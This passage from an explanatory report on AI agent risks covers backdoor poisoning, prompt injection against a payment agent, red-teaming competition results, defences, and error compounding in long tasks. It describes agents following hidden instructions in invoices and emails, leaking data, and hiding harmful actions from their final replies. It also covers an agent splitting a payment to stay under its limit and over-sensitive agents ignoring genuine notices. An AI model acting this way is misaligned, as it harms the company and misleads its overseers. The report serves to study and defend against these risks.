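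Evasion therefore has larger consequences in an agent when the wrong choice is also a valid action, as "pay" always is for the paying agent.

### Poisoning and backdoors

One kind of data poisoning plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model with very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

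In an agent, a backdoor can trigger harmful actions as well as gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 0.1% came from poisoned documents. Many of these documents looked like routine technical notes and stated that a certain kind of file path called for a certain command. The command downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it, so the attacker can change what the command does at any time. The researchers then trained the models on clean data to work as agents that operate a computer through typed commands.

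The backdoor survived, and the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command for 92.7% of requests that contained such a path, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models almost never produced the command without the trigger, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

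Hu and colleagues ran each request 32 times and counted it toward the 92.7% if the command appeared at least once. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of 32 independent tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^{32}$, which reaches 92.7% when $p$ is about 8%. The average success rate on a single try could therefore be as low as 8%, which is still serious for an agent that meets the trigger every day.

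The attack also needed far more documents than the 250 that produced gibberish. At 0.1% of the training text, it used about 500,000. With only 2,500 documents and a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the largest model produced the command for 1.4% of requests. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Souly and colleagues measured gibberish during the first stage of training, before clean training could weaken the effect. Still, a few hundred documents may not be enough to make a model perform a planted action reliably.

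Under the inheritance test, this backdoor belongs to the model, because the model would write the same command even without a harness. The harness adds the ability to run it.

Poisoning also takes a new form, because developers often train a small agent on recordings of a stronger agent at work. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on these recordings. Without touching the training data, the attacker plants hidden instructions in a web page or tool that the stronger agent uses during recording. The stronger agent follows the instructions and leaks some private data, and the small agent learns to do the same.

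In a customer-service test, a small agent followed planted instructions 17% of the time before training and every time after training on about 4,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. Its success at ordinary tasks also rose from 23% to 44%, so the developer would have seen an improvement. In a web-browsing test, the rate of leaks rose from 41% to 92%.

Attackers who can add examples to the data directly need even fewer. Boisvert and colleagues found that 100 poisoned examples led to leaks in 97% of customer-service tasks, while 40 had no effect. After further training on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. Three rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for completing tasks, also left it almost unchanged, because an agent can leak data and still complete its task.

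### Privacy attacks

In membership inference, an attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models tend to assign higher confidence to examples they trained on, so the attacker compares the model's confidence on that record with its confidence on similar records. A rival might use this to learn whether a company's auditors examined a particular supplier's invoices.

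An attacker can run membership inference on training data against the model alone, and the agent around it adds little. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) excludes attacks on the model's internals because they "do not fundamentally worsen" in agents. Its example is model inversion, which reconstructs training data, but the same reasoning seems to cover membership inference. The exclusion is a judgement about the survey's scope and not an experimental result, but it makes membership inference the best candidate for a risk that carries over unchanged.

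An agent also has private data that its model never trained on. *MRMMIA* (Chen, Pang and Wang, 2026) describes an attack that tries to find out whether a particular statement is in a chat agent's memory. The attack asks the agent several questions about the statement's details, such as the date and place of a purchase, and asks how it knows. A second model then scores how well the answers match the statement. Asking about several details helps to distinguish a stored fact from a good guess.

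The attack identified between 45% and 91% of the stored statements across two memory systems and three sets of conversations, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Asking the agent directly about each statement identified none at that rate. However, the attacker already had the exact statement and could question the agent freely. A supplier who exchanges emails with the paying agent might be in that position if the agent keeps one memory for all suppliers. The supplier could then check a rumour that a competitor had agreed to a 5% discount.

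The record of an agent's tool calls can also reveal private information. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 fictional users and 4,000 agent runs to test whether four language models could infer facts about the users from the tool calls alone. The models succeeded in 26.25% of cases, compared with 17.97% for guesses based on what is common. The gain is modest, but it grew when the attacker could link several sessions to the same user.

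In both studies, the private information came from the agent's memory or actions. Without the agent, there would be no leak, so these leaks are new forms of an old risk and not strictly inherited.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift can cause errors in the language model inside the paying agent as well as in the fraud model. For example, a new tax rule might change the layout of every invoice. To apply the inheritance test, the company can give the language model one of the new invoices and ask for the total. If the answer is wrong, the agent has inherited the weakness, and the consequences are larger because the agent pays that amount.

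Distribution shift can also cause the software that guards an agent to fail. Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector that learns the normal patterns of activity inside a model and flags anything unusual. It flagged every backdoored task, but also 97% of harmless tasks in the customer-service test and every harmless task in the web-browsing test. In the customer-service test, the detector had learned normal activity mostly from general examples of tool use, so it flagged ordinary airline bookings as unusual. A company that stopped its agent at every alarm would get almost no work done.

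Distribution shift can also weaken attacks. Liu and colleagues trained their image patch for one position on the page, where it fooled the model in 11 of 12 tries. It failed in all 96 tries at eight other positions.

Neither result measures how much an agent's decisions worsen when its documents change. To find out, the company could run the agent on old and new invoice layouts, give the same pages to the model alone, and compare the model's misread totals with the agent's wrong payments. The agent might do better than the model if it checks each total against the order, or worse if it writes a misread total into the ledger and relies on it later.

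### Biased decisions

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 10% of the company's honest invoices come from foreign suppliers, and that the fraud model wrongly flags 11% of those but only 1% of the others. The overall rate is still 2%, but foreign suppliers receive about 1,099 of the 1,998 false alarms. The model could learn this bias from the auditors' labels. If the auditors examined foreign suppliers more closely in the past, they found more of the fraud there and missed more elsewhere.

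The model is equally biased whether a clerk reviews its flags or an agent blocks every flagged invoice, but with the agent, the bias affects who gets paid rather than how long they wait. A foreign supplier may wait an extra day for its money when a clerk reviews the flags, while the agent leaves one in nine of that supplier's honest invoices unpaid.

Hiring raises the same problem with higher stakes. NIST's January outline includes a predictive AI model that reads résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and automates the first round of screening. The employer then updates the model with the results of interviews and hires. Applicants whom the model wrongly rejects are never interviewed, so the update contains no evidence of the mistakes.

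A recruiting agent may make several such choices about the same person: whose profile to open, whom to contact and whom to recommend. Suppose each choice passes 90% of equally qualified applicants from one group and 80% from another. If the choices are independent, 73% of the first group and 51% of the second remain after all three. In practice the gap may be smaller, because a model that rates a résumé highly once will probably do so again.

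The agent experiments described above all concern attacks, and none compares how an agent treats different groups. To test for bias, researchers would give both the model and the agent résumés that differ only in the applicants' names, then compare the model's scores with the agent's list of people to interview. A small gap in scores between groups can become a large gap in interviews if many applicants score close to the cut-off.

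## Risks that agents take over from generative AI

The language model that drafts replies to suppliers can invent a fact, help with a harmful request, reveal private data or follow an instruction that a stranger hid in an email. The paying agent runs on the same kind of model and can fail in the same ways, but no employee reads its output before it takes effect.

### Invented facts

Suppose an employee asks a chatbot for a script that extracts the totals from PDF invoices. The script needs a software package (ready-made code from a public library) whose name the model made up. When the employee tries to install it, she gets an error message and looks for something else. A coding agent runs the install command itself, gets the same error and can try another package. The agent may have the advantage, since it can detect within seconds that the package does not exist.

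An attacker can exploit the mistake by guessing which package names models tend to invent and publishing malicious packages under those names. The installation then succeeds instead of returning an error, and the attacker's code runs with the agent's permissions. Kim and colleagues list malicious packages among the ways an outsider can attack an agent without giving it any instructions. A hurried employee could install the same package, so the agent has inherited the mistake, but it also removes the pause in which somebody might check who published the package.

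An accuracy score also means something different when an agent acts on its answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 answered factual questions from memory more often than Mythos 5 did. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was about the same.

Two models with equal scores can have very different costs when an agent acts on their answers. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions about payment terms. Model A gets 60 right and 10 wrong and declines 30, while model B gets 70 right and 20 wrong and declines 10. Both score 50 if wrong answers are subtracted from right ones. If the agent acts on every answer, each wrong answer costs €500 and each declined question costs €10 of a clerk's time, then A costs €5,300 and B costs €10,100.

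### Harmful requests

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. A dishonest employee who asks a chatbot how to disguise payments to himself as consulting fees will probably get a refusal. He could instead tell the payment agent to add a new supplier and pay the attached invoice. That request looks like ordinary work because he does not mention that he owns the supplier.

The idea of inheritance is harder to apply when a model refuses an openly harmful request in a chat but carries it out as an agent. Under the inheritance test, this failure does not count as inherited, because the model refuses the request when it has no tools. Something in the agent's setting, perhaps the long technical context or the instruction to finish the task, has weakened one of the model's safeguards.

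Anthropic's tests suggest that models with similar safety in chat can differ in how reliably they refuse malicious requests as agents. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 about as safe in conversation as Sonnet 4.6, but much more reliable at refusing malicious requests in Claude Code, its coding agent. Sonnet 5 also refused more harmless requests there. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model's conversation results were broadly comparable to Opus 5's, but as an agent it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of all the models compared. It also helped most often with legitimate security work and with "dual-use" tasks, which can serve defenders or attackers. Anthropic ran these agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.

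Some of a chatbot's caution comes from the product around the model. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where safety instructions precede every conversation, than through the API without such instructions. A company that builds its own agent normally uses the API, so it has to supply its own safety instructions.

Another risk is that a model accepts a false claim of authority. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. If an employee falsely writes that the finance director has approved a payment, a chatbot can only produce text, but the paying agent can send the money. To avoid relying on the model's judgement, the company can have the harness check its own records for the approval.

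The largest test of whether people can get agents to break their rules was a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated deployments. In one deployment, contestants got a shopping agent to buy a gun even though its instructions gave the user's age as 14. Attacks made directly through the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions on average. Contestants also got every model to break every kind of rule at least once.

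It is probably harder to persuade later models to drop their restrictions. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to such attempts, known as jailbreaks, than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer runs.

### Leaks of private data

A drafting model can reveal only what is in its prompt or what it memorised in training, while an agent can also fetch data. In one of the 2025 competition's examples, a user of a medical assistant persuaded it over several messages to open another patient's records and disclose them. The model made the bad decision, but it needed a tool to get the records.

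An agent can also deliver the data to the attacker, because it sends its own emails. Kim and colleagues cite real cases in which attackers used prompt injection to access private GitHub repositories, and others in which confidential information leaked through malicious attachments and email forwarding.

The company can limit such leaks without changing the model, by letting the agent see only the records of the supplier whose invoice it is processing. The agent would then have nothing to reveal about other suppliers, but it could no longer notice that two suppliers had billed for the same delivery.

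### Why prompt injection works

Both direct and indirect prompt injection work because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. In direct prompt injection, the malicious instruction arrives with the user's input.

The harness marks which parts of the stream come from the developer, the user and the tools, and developers train models to give the developer's part priority, but no software enforces this priority. Attackers can imitate the markers. They can also imitate the model's own reasoning, so that the model appears to have already considered and approved the harmful action.

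*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes agent hijacking as a new version of an old problem in computer security. For example, web forms that pasted a visitor's text into a database command allowed the visitor to add commands. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Current language models have no equivalent way to keep instructions separate from other text.

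A strict separation between instructions and data would be hard to build, because a supplier's invoice is supposed to influence how much the agent pays and when. The model has to use the line "due in 30 days" and ignore a line telling it to use a different bank account, although both appear in the same document.

### A hidden instruction in an invoice

Suppose an attacker sends an invoice with a line of white text on a white background. A person cannot see the line, but software can extract it. The line says that the supplier's bank account has changed and that the system should update its records before paying.

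In the first stage, the extra words can at most raise or lower the fraud score. If the company scores invoices with a language model, the attacker could add an instruction to score the invoice as safe.

In the second stage, the drafting model reads the invoice and an email asking about payment. Its draft may confirm the new account as though the company had verified it. The employee might spot this, particularly if she knows the supplier.

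*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks of this kind on models that draft compliance documents from source material. On average, the attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 55.8% of the time against GPT-4o and 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. Four types of attack, including attempts to override the model's instructions or extract data, worked on Sonnet 5 between 0% and 5% of the time, so at least one other type must have worked much more often. The source documents were synthetic, and real ones may be messier.

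In the third stage, the same line can cost the company money. The paying agent reads the invoice, plans to update the supplier's record, and does so. It then checks the payment details against the record, finds that they match, and pays the attacker. The model would probably write the same plan from the same text even without tools, so the agent has inherited the weakness from the model. The injected text may also persist in the agent's memory or, in the fourth stage, pass to a supplier's agent.

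### How often injection succeeds

CAISI's post, first published in January 2025, showed that a low attack success rate can be misleading. Its staff used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich in which an agent doing an ordinary task encounters data containing malicious instructions. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using one set of office tasks and tested them on held-out tasks. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank. The model is long out of date, but testing only old attacks can still understate the risk.

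A faulty test can also exaggerate the danger. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a reported attack rate of 62.8% for a small Llama model and got 0% after correcting the test. Some of the hidden instructions in the original test had never reached the model, and the scoring was also at fault. In the corrected test, the model read the malicious text in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed it.

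In the 2025 competition, indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The gap was widest when contestants tried to make an agent take a forbidden action, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Contestants could choose their scenarios and methods, so these figures do not isolate the effect of attacking indirectly rather than directly.

A second Gray Swan competition dealt only with indirect injection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Contestants wrote the text that would appear in an email, file or web page. To win, they had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing in its final reply that anything was wrong. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and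 leave it out of its summary.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

These rates could be too high for the agent that makes payments, because contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while real attackers often would not. The rates could also be too low, because they count only attacks that stayed hidden, and an honest report from the agent is of limited help once the money has gone to the wrong account. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate, and its final reply hid the action in about half of those.

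Attacks that beat Opus 4.5, the strongest model, also tended to work on other models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 such attacks on the other models, and they worked 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent it was in a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, with only small changes in wording. An attacker who does not know which model the company uses could therefore start with attacks that have beaten a strong one.

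The companies' own results from 2026 are lower, though their tests differ too much for a ranking:

- **Anthropic.** The Decoder, a news site, reports that attacks on a browser agent running Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. In a Gray Swan test that gave attackers 15 attempts, the success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test that Anthropic reported.
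- **OpenAI.** TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives August figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct attacks by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find attacks, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time.
- **Google.** A comparison by the news site VentureBeat in June found no published injection results for the Gemini 3 models. Dziemian and colleagues do provide an outside measurement: attacks collected in the competition worked on Gemini 3 Pro 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

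A score of zero in 129 scenarios is good but doesn't rule out failure. If the scenarios were a random sample of those the agent would meet, the result would rule out only failure rates above about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. It also applies only to the attacks that Anthropic tried. Gray Swan has continued its competition to find new ones, with rounds through August 2026. Reflection AI is co-sponsoring a further three-week contest that targets the harnesses companies use.

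### One attempt and many attempts

An attacker whose first invoice fails can send another. If the attempts are independent and each has probability $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$, the same formula as for repeated tries at triggering a backdoor. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

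Real attempts are not independent, and success rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. CAISI repeated five malicious tasks 25 times each. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for up to 100 attempts in a Gray Swan test. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for up to 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 while it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

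| Model | Success on one attempt | Success over many attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If scenario $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$, the correct figure is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^n$ over the scenarios, which is lower than the result of applying the formula to the average rate. If attacks on Opus 4.5 never succeed in 37% of scenarios and succeed 7.5% of the time in the rest, the predicted rates are 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after 10 and 63% after 100. The measured rates were 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. This close fit is not strong evidence, because there are two adjustable numbers and only three results to match.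 Even if the explanation is right, a better attack might succeed in some of the scenarios where these attacks never do.

The company therefore needs to know how many attacks it will face as well as how often each one works. If three invoices a month carry an attack with a 1% chance of success, the company can expect about one hijacking every three years. A persistent attacker could send 100 varied invoices and succeed within a week. The harness can make this harder by suspending a supplier after the first suspicious invoice, but only if it detects the failed attempts.

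### Training models to resist

Developers can train a model on examples of injection until it learns to ignore them. This requires little effort from the user. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 suggests that models are improving, although Anthropic may have changed more than the training.

Greater general ability does not seem to be enough to protect a model from prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to these attacks, and the link could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini.

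Training models to resist injection has also fallen short when attackers adapted. Meta built SecAlign-70B for this purpose, but Dziemian and colleagues describe it, along with other open models, as generally less robust. Successful attacks on it became more frequent partway through the competition, possibly because contestants had found a working method and reused it.

A model can become so sensitive to suspicious content that it ignores legitimate content. For example, an agent that disregards every notice of a changed bank account will keep paying a supplier's old account after a genuine change. To measure this problem, testers have to include honest documents that contain requests, as well as malicious ones.

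### Filters

A filter is separate software that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it. It might block an invoice that contains instructions to an AI system or stop a payment that does not fit the task.

Filters often perform better in their designers' tests than against people trying to beat them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest in which people attacked five defences on AgentDojo tasks. An attack counted only if the agent completed both the malicious task and the user's own task, so a successful attack could easily go unnoticed. Dziemian and colleagues cite this work as evidence that adaptive attacks can easily get past defences with a reported attack rate of 0%.

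Anthropic reports that extra safeguards for Opus 4.6 lowered attackers' success rate after 200 attempts at the graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model had a 0% attack success rate over 200 attempts, even without the safeguards. The environment seems to have mattered more than the safeguards, though the two settings also involved different tasks.

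The usual drawback of a filter is false alarms. Anthropic accepts this in Fable 5.1's filters against cyberattacks, which it says will continue to block some harmless requests. These filters are meant to stop misuse by users, not prompt injection.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A third approach is to limit what can happen if the model follows a hidden instruction. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that restrict an agent's abilities and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions, but they did not test any of these designs in their competition.

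For the paying agent, such a design could work as follows:

1. The company fixes the sequence of steps before anyone opens the invoice: extract the details, find the matching order, look up the supplier's account on file, and pay.
2. A model with no tools reads the invoice and fills in a form with the supplier number, order number, amount and due date.
3. Ordinary software checks the form. The amount must be a number and must match the order.
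4. The harness pays the account on file.

The hidden line can still corrupt the form, for example by changing the due date. It cannot update the bank account, because no step allows that and the form has no field for it. This protection does not depend on the model recognising the attack, so an attacker cannot get around it with better wording.

Fixing the sequence of steps in advance makes the system less flexible. If an honest supplier writes that half the goods will arrive next month and asks for half the money now, the sequence has no step for that, and a clerk has to deal with it. Kim and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, since an agent that can choose its steps, sources and tools more freely also gives an attacker more openings. A system with every step fixed in advance may no longer count as an agent under the loop definition.

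There is little good evidence on how much defences against attacks reduce an agent's success on ordinary tasks. In *Silent Failures*, a defence that restricted the agent's tools reduced its success from 91.7% to 83.3%, a difference of one task out of 12. The test could not show any benefit from the defence, because the model resisted every attack without it.

Separating instructions from data also does not protect against false data. Kim and colleagues treat false data as a separate attack and give false values for financial parameters as an example. A fake invoice for €9,000 that copies a real order number contains no instruction. If the amount matches the order, an agent built to the design above will pay it. The money will go to the real supplier, which may not have delivered the goods, or to the attacker if the attacker has also persuaded a clerk to change the account on file.

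A prompt injection that changes a payment can also make the agent's summary of it look normal. Anyone who approves large payments or new accounts should therefore see the amount and account number taken directly from the payment order.

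## Errors and overreach across many steps

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most of its long jobs. Suppose the company also has the paying agent match every line of the bank statement to the ledger at the end of each month. The job takes 100 steps, and each step starts from the balance that the previous one left.

### A simple model of long runs

If the agent makes a mistake at each step with probability $p$, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it gets one step right with probability $1-p$, two with probability $(1-p)^2$, and all $n$ with probability

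$$P(\text{no mistake in } n \text{ steps}) = (1-p)^n.$$

An agent with a 1% chance of a mistake per step completes 10 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same equation for the number of steps that a model can complete with success rate $s$, which gives $n = \ln s / \ln(1-p)$. For a success rate of 50%, that is about 69 steps when $p$ is 1% and 693 when it is 0.1%. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on single steps can do jobs ten times as long, though a short test would barely show the improvement. In their test, GPT-5 could look up and add 2,176 numbers in one reply with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If errors were independent, these results would imply error rates of about 0.01% and 0.05% per number, and the two models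 would score 99.9% and 99.5% on a ten-number test.

The formula treats every mistake as final, but an agent may notice a mistake and repair it. If it repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes, the chance of finishing with no unrepaired mistakes is $(1-(1-r)p)^n$. With $p$ at 1% and $r$ at 90%, repair raises the chance over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. But the repair has to come before the harm. The agent can correct a wrong ledger match the next day, but it may never recover a payment to the wrong account.

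Telling a model to check its own work may not achieve a high $r$. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck a running total at every turn, Google's Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then fell sharply. Qwen3 models that reason before answering hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself. The paying agent would do better to compare its total with the bank's closing balance, which does not depend on the agent's arithmetic.

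### What a clean test record can promise

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test steps without a mistake. Since $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$, the test rules out only error rates above about 0.1% per step, at 95% confidence. An agent with a 0.1% error rate has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in a job of 1,000 steps.

To show that a 1,000-step job has at most a 5% chance of a mistake, the company would need about 58,000 steps without a mistake or 59 complete jobs without one, which take about the same number of steps. The complete jobs are better evidence because they support the conclusion even if mistakes within a job are not independent.

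### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's error rate stays constant over a long task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. If errors were independent and equally likely at every turn, the error rate would have to be at least 4.5% from the start to produce that result, so the rate must have risen during the task.

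Accuracy may have fallen over many turns because the text grew longer or because the model's earlier mistakes led to new ones. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, and larger models were no less prone to this than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text will also continue a pattern of mistakes.

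The Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many current agents use reasoning models, so they may be much less prone to repeating their own mistakes. But the experiment counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even to a wrong total, so a reasoning model can score well on every later turn and still finish with the wrong total. Similarly, if the paying agent records €1,240 as €12,400 at step 20, it can do the remaining 80 steps correctly and still report a false balance.

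The effect may also occur in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent tests and looked for agents repeating or building on earlier mistakes. They found this in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, which sets questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These figures depend on how the researchers interpreted the descriptions and do not show that earlier mistakes caused later ones.

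### Failure rates and task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how well agents do on tasks of different lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need to finish the task, and the agent usually works several times faster.

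Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard rate could explain METR's results. A hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next short stretch of a task, for an agent that has not failed yet. If it is constant, success falls with task length $t$ as

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord called the evidence "merely suggestive", and thought that the pattern might mean that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

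Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that later analyses, including one by Ord, fitted the data better with a hazard rate that falls as a task goes on. Zhao argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show that the rate falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose agents fail 5% of the time per hour on half of all tasks and 50% per hour on the other half. Overall success is 72.5% for one-hour tasks, 57.6% for two-hour tasks and 49.1% for three-hour tasks. The failure rate appears to fall from 27.5% in the first hour to 20.5% in the second and 14.8% in the third, although it never changes within any individual task.

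Tasks do seem to differ in this way. In an example from METR, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs of the same task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Running a failed task again is therefore less useful than it would be under the simple model.

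Zhao also tested whether the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to carry out a chain of small calculations in which each result fed into the next. The short version of each task had 24 steps, and the long version had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. In 800 runs of each version, the model got the first 24 steps right 697 times in the short version and 573 times in the long one. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the length from 48 to 96 steps lowered the success rate on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points.

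The longer lists of numbers in the prompt were the largest cause, accounting for about half the effect on the second model. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the long task separately, with the correct starting value, its error rate fell to about the level of the short task. The company might get a similar benefit by dividing the monthly job into days and starting each day from the bank's own balance. The experiments used two fairly small models on pure calculation, so the effect may differ for agents that use tools.

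The result also makes METR's data harder to interpret. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs found evidence against a falling hazard rate for several of the strongest models, but this holds only if early steps are equally hard in short and long tasks. METR's data do not yet establish whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

### Better models and longer jobs

METR published new figures on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

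An agent with a long time horizon can still be unreliable. If an agent succeeded half the time on tasks that last a 40-hour working week, and its hazard rate were constant, it would reach 80% success on tasks of about 13 hours and 99% on tasks of about 35 minutes. A company using an agent to pay invoices would probably want better than 99%. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

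The horizons themselves are uncertain:

- Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's earlier set of tasks had few long ones, and METR considered results above 16 hours unreliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added much longer tasks.
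- METR (2026) found in March that correcting one mistake in its statistical model lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.
- Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
- Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures.

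Even if models improve as fast as METR's figures suggest, the risk per job may not fall. If the error rate halves from 1% to 0.5% and a company keeps assigning 100-step jobs, the chance of completing a job without mistakes rises from 37% to 61%. If it instead assigns 400-step jobs, the chance falls to 13%. A company that always assigns jobs at the model's 50% horizon will see half of them fail, however good the model becomes. Each failure may also do more damage, since longer jobs usually involve more money or more work to redo.

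### Harm without an error

The formulas above count mistakes, but an agent can do harm without making one. The paying agent did so when it split a €12,400 invoice into two payments, each below its limit.

Two tasks can also conflict. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sets up a computer to produce lighting effects for a game, using a particular version of the graphics driver. Later the agent has to train a model on the same machine and plans to install a newer driver. The update suits the new task but would stop the lighting software from working. Checking the update alone would not reveal the problem, because it depends on the agent's earlier setup. The scenario is invented, but it requires no attacker or false information. Xiong and colleagues class it with other risks that begin with the agent, such as acting on a wrong assumption or following an instruction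 too literally.

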